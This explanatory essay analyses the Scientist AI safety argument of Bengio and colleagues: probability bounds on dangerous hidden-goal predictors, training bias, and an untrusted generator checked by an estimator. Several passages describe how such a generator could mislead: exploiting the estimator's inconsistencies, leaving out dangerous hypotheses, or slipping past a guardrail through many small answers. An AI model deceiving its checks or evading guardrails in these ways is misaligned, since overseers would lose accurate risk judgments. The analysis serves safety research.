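Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Serious harm to 100 users might require the guardrail to miss 100 dangerous messages for each of them, or 10,000 in total. If one predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction of predictors that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this calculation only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

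Real errors would probably be far from independent, because they all come from one network. If the guardrail misjudges the same 100 kinds of message for every user, the fraction is 10⁻²⁰⁰. If a single misconception, such as treating isolation from friends as healthy, causes all the mistakes, the fraction is 1 percent.

### Where a figure like 10⁻¹⁸ comes from

An appendix to the 2026 paper analyzes an idealized case geometrically. Suppose a predictor's errors can vary in 1,000 independent directions, roughly one per question, and 20 of these directions matter for the harm. If the loss fixes the total squared error, the predictors in a band form the surface of a sphere. Spread evenly over that surface, they have on average 2 percent of their squared error in the 20 harm-relevant directions. Call a predictor dangerous if that share is at least 10 percent. Then

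dangerous fraction ≤ exp( −(d/2) × [ v log(v/p) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − p)) ] )

where d is the number of directions, v is the danger threshold and p is the harm-relevant share of the directions. With d = 1,000, v = 0.1 and p = 0.02, the square bracket equals 0.0843 and the exponent is −42.15. The dangerous fraction is therefore at most about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is below 10⁻¹⁸. Other inputs give very different results:

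| Independent directions | Harm-relevant directions | Danger threshold | Bound on the dangerous fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.10 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 1,000 | 40 | 0.10 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.05 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 50 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The last row is the most worrying case if the generator is a neural network. It has the same proportion of harm-relevant directions as the first row, but fewer directions in total. When a network answers 1,000 questions with shared weights, its errors may vary in only a few dozen independent ways, and the bound then offers little protection.

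The small number also depends on an even spread over the sphere. Real networks have flat directions, along which the weights can change a lot while the loss barely changes. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous errors may not be rare if the errors relevant to harm lie along such directions. But the calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts overestimates of harm as dangerous as well as underestimates.

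Their general formula adds corrections for what the sphere leaves out:

dangerous fraction after training ≤ exp( K_train + K_init + log N − dΨ )

Here dΨ measures the rarity and equals 42.15 in the example. N is the number of error patterns that could lead to the harm. A million patterns would add 13.8 to the exponent and raise the bound to about 5 × 10⁻¹³. K_init covers any bias in the random starting weights. This bias may help, since a network that starts with answers near 50 percent overestimates most harms. K_train covers the effect of training, and the 10⁻¹⁸ figure assumes that K_train is zero.

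### Training also finds rare networks

The rarity of agents among random networks is, on its own, weak evidence that training won't produce one, because training is designed to find rare networks. In a November talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) used the game of Go to explain why agents are rare. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good moves, random play succeeds with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. Yet training has produced Go programs that beat every human player.

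Competent language models are rare in the same sense. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) puts the chance of randomly drawing weights that behave almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small language model, at about 1 in 10^360,000,000. The chance of drawing some equally good model must be higher. Nobody would expect to find one by guessing, but training produced Pythia.

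The 2026 argument answers this well. Training can find a Go program or a language model because small improvements change the reward or the loss, which guides the search. Consequence-invariant training gives no such guidance toward a pattern of errors that would cause harm. And because Bengio and colleagues compare networks within a band, the rarity of accurate networks doesn't affect the comparison, which depends only on the share of dangerous networks among those with the same loss.

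The bound then depends on whether training is unbiased among networks with the same loss. Scherlis and Belrose's experiments bear on this through the *volume hypothesis*, the idea that training favors behaviors that occupy more of the space of possible weights. If the strongest form of this hypothesis holds, the chance that training produces a given network depends only on its loss and how common it is at the start, so C_bad would be close to 1.

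Scherlis and Belrose think the strong form is probably false for real networks. They endorse a weaker form that compares whole regions of the space, and they found that networks that generalize badly occupy smaller volumes. They also suggest that popular optimizers such as Adam partly cancel the advantage of large volumes. The hypothesis therefore gives some support for C_bad being small, but the choice of optimizer could change it.

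The same work also suggests a reason for doubt. Scherlis and Belrose treat a small volume as a sign of complexity and expect simple behaviors to take up more space, but a coordinated pattern of errors can also be simple. For example, a network could be honest except that it divides every estimate of harm by ten. This short rule would produce thousands of errors, all in the dangerous direction. If the rule takes 30 bits to specify, this network might occupy about a billionth of the honest network's volume, which is small but far larger than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

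Bengio and colleagues require a meaningful share of training questions to be about harm, so the rule would raise the loss. That would put the network in a higher-loss band, where it should be compared with other networks that have the same loss. No one knows how common simple dangerous rules are in such a band.

### What nobody has measured

The theorem assumes that C_bad is finite, but doesn't show that it is small. In the sphere example, a C_bad of 10¹⁸ would raise the bound to about one half. Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be much smaller because, without a signal about consequences, training can favor dangerous networks only through accidental correlations. For example, dangerous networks might happen to have unusually small gradients, so training would tend to stop at them.

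They propose testing for such correlations by collecting networks with nearly the same loss and checking whether gradients, curvature or the optimizer's state predict which ones behave dangerously on a proxy task. Accurate predictions would suggest that C_bad is large.

R_shell is also hard to measure. An adversarial search that found many dangerous networks in a band would refute a low estimate, but Bengio and colleagues point out that an unsuccessful search wouldn't confirm one. Drawing random networks doesn't help either, because at the odds Scherlis and Belrose calculated, the sample would never include a competent one.

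The random starting weights also matter. The 2026 design rules out starting the predictor from an existing language model, while the short-term plan of 2025 was to build a guardrail by fine-tuning one. A model trained on human text may already have picked up human goals, so the rarity of goals in random networks is weak evidence that it has none.

The honest posterior also has to be safe behind its guardrail. If it isn't, networks close to it are probably dangerous too, and R_shell could be near 1. Checking each answer separately isn't enough. If the guardrail allows any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by less than 0.01, a thousand answers that each raise them by 0.009 could together raise them by 9, which multiplies the odds by about 8,100. Bengio and colleagues treat the safety of the whole sequence of answers as an additional assumption that developers would have to establish for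 each deployment.

### How far the bound covers the generator

The theorem is about the probabilities the system reports, including any averaging over the generator's proposals. A generator that leads the estimator to understate harm can therefore make the combined predictor dangerous in the theorem's sense.

But the system can also show the generator's proposed statements to a user as an explanation, and the user may act on them. The theorem puts no limit on the chance that these explanations are manipulative. A similar theorem for a GFlowNet generator would need three things that the 2026 paper does not supply: bands based on the balance loss, a definition of dangerous proposals, and an estimate of how much GFlowNet training favors such proposals.

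LawZero similarly says that the argument addresses hidden goals in the predictor and depends on assumptions, so it is not an absolute guarantee. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agentic systems built on top of the predictor.

Forum critics of the 2025 proposal raised objections that the later theorem doesn't settle. One suspected that selecting for accuracy could itself produce a deceptive agent. C_bad formalizes this suspicion, since it would be large if accurate networks tended to be dangerous for reasons nobody intended. Another critic imagined asking the system how to cure cancer and getting a plan that involved building an agent. That could happen without any inner optimizer, because the plan might be an honest answer to the question, and only the guardrail could stop it.

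### A generator that may mislead

The 2026 design moves the weighing of theories from the generator to a neutral estimator, so Fornasiere and colleagues can tolerate a generator that sometimes misleads. Safety then depends less on whether the generator has goals than on whether it can get the estimator to accept a false statement.

Suppose a hospital asks how likely a new drug is to damage the liver. The record shows that the manufacturer wrote, "The drug does not block enzyme E." With illustrative numbers, the system could handle the question as follows:

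1. The generator proposes statements that may bear on the answer. It has to include the manufacturer's claim as a statement about the world: "The drug does not block enzyme E." It also adds a misleading one: "The drug never reaches the liver."
2. The estimator gives each statement a probability. It gives the manufacturer's claim 70 percent and the misleading statement 2 percent.
3. The program draws truth values for both statements from these probabilities, and the estimator gives the chance of liver damage in each case. The chance is 1 percent if the drug never reaches the liver. If it does, the chance is 4 percent when the enzyme works normally and 50 percent when the drug blocks it.
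4. The program averages over many draws and gets about 17.5 percent. It can repeat the process with other sets of statements and average those results too.
5. A guardrail compares the risk with a limit set by people. With a limit of 10 percent, it rejects the treatment. The proposed statements can accompany the result as an explanation.

The misleading statement barely affected the average because its weight was only 2 percent. A chatbot that wrote the same statement in its chain of thought might continue as if it were true and estimate the risk at 1 percent.

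If the estimator were perfectly consistent, the generator couldn't change the answer. By the law of total probability, splitting a question into cases and averaging over them gives back the original probability, whichever cases one chooses. Real estimators are inconsistent, which makes the generator useful but also lets a bad one influence the answer. For example, a network's direct estimate of the risk may be 5 percent, but its estimate after accounting for the enzyme may be 17.5 percent.

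### Provers and verifiers

Fornasiere and colleagues compare this division of labor to proof systems in complexity theory, where a powerful but untrusted *prover* tries to convince a limited but trustworthy *verifier*. In Sudoku, for example, filling in a large grid can be very hard, but checking a finished one only requires looking at each row, column and box. The verifier doesn't need to know how the prover found the solution or whether the prover is honest.

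Fornasiere and colleagues cite 1998 work by Arora and co-authors on proofs that a verifier can check by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen symbols, however long the proof is. If the claim is false, the verifier rejects any purported proof at least half the time, so a false claim has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten independent checks.

This guarantee is called *soundness*, and it holds against every possible prover. The verifier also follows a fixed rule that the prover can't influence. The estimator has no comparable guarantee. It is a neural network whose errors a generator could learn to exploit, and the generator's proposals affect what the estimator learns.

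A Sudoku checker can also be much simpler than a solver, but a forum critic argued that a more intelligent agent could probably fool a less intelligent Scientist AI about the purpose of its actions. Bengio's group had accepted much of this in 2025 by requiring a guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it guards. The same concern applies inside the Scientist AI if the generator becomes much better at constructing arguments than the estimator is at judging them.

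Long arguments are especially difficult because every step can look plausible even when the conclusion is false. If an argument has 100 steps, each with a 99 percent chance of being true given the ones before, the chance that all are true is only 37 percent. The estimator is supposed to carry this uncertainty through to the conclusion. Bengio and colleagues argue that training penalizes an estimator whose probabilities for the steps don't fit its probability for the conclusion, so a misleading chain would usually raise the loss. This penalty makes such chains less likely, but the estimator can still be wrong.

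The estimator also has to interpret the statements as people do. When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the program might be hardest, he named the risk that the meanings of unobserved statements would drift. If "the drug is safe" came to mean "the manufacturer considers the drug safe", the estimator could give it an accurate probability and still mislead the hospital. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing for drift with paraphrases, translations and contradictions.

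Bengio expects such a system's confident answers to be trustworthy if it has enough data and computing power, although it might still fail to report something it could have worked out. He therefore describes the approach as sufficient for safety, even though it doesn't fully solve the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, or getting a network to report everything it has learned. A guardrail can block an action when the answer is "unknown".

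If the estimator is accurate, the check protects against false claims. A generator with a hidden goal can assert that a drug never reaches the liver, invent a reassuring mechanism or write a persuasive argument, but each statement affects the answer only as much as its estimated probability allows.

The check doesn't cover which hypotheses the generator proposes. Suppose the hospital's record doesn't mention the enzyme, and the generator proposes only that the drug never reaches the liver. The estimator again gives this 2 percent, but without the enzyme, it puts the risk at 5 percent if the drug does reach the liver. The average is 4.9 percent, so the treatment passes the 10 percent limit even though the generator got no false statement accepted. The rule about including recorded claims helps only with dangers that somebody has already written about, and drawing several sets of statements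 helps only if one of them includes the enzyme. In a proof system, the verifier rejects a claim if the prover leaves out a necessary step, but here leaving out a danger can make the action look safer. A single well-supported hypothesis can be enough to block an action, but the absence of one is reassuring only if the generator would probably have found such a hypothesis if it existed.
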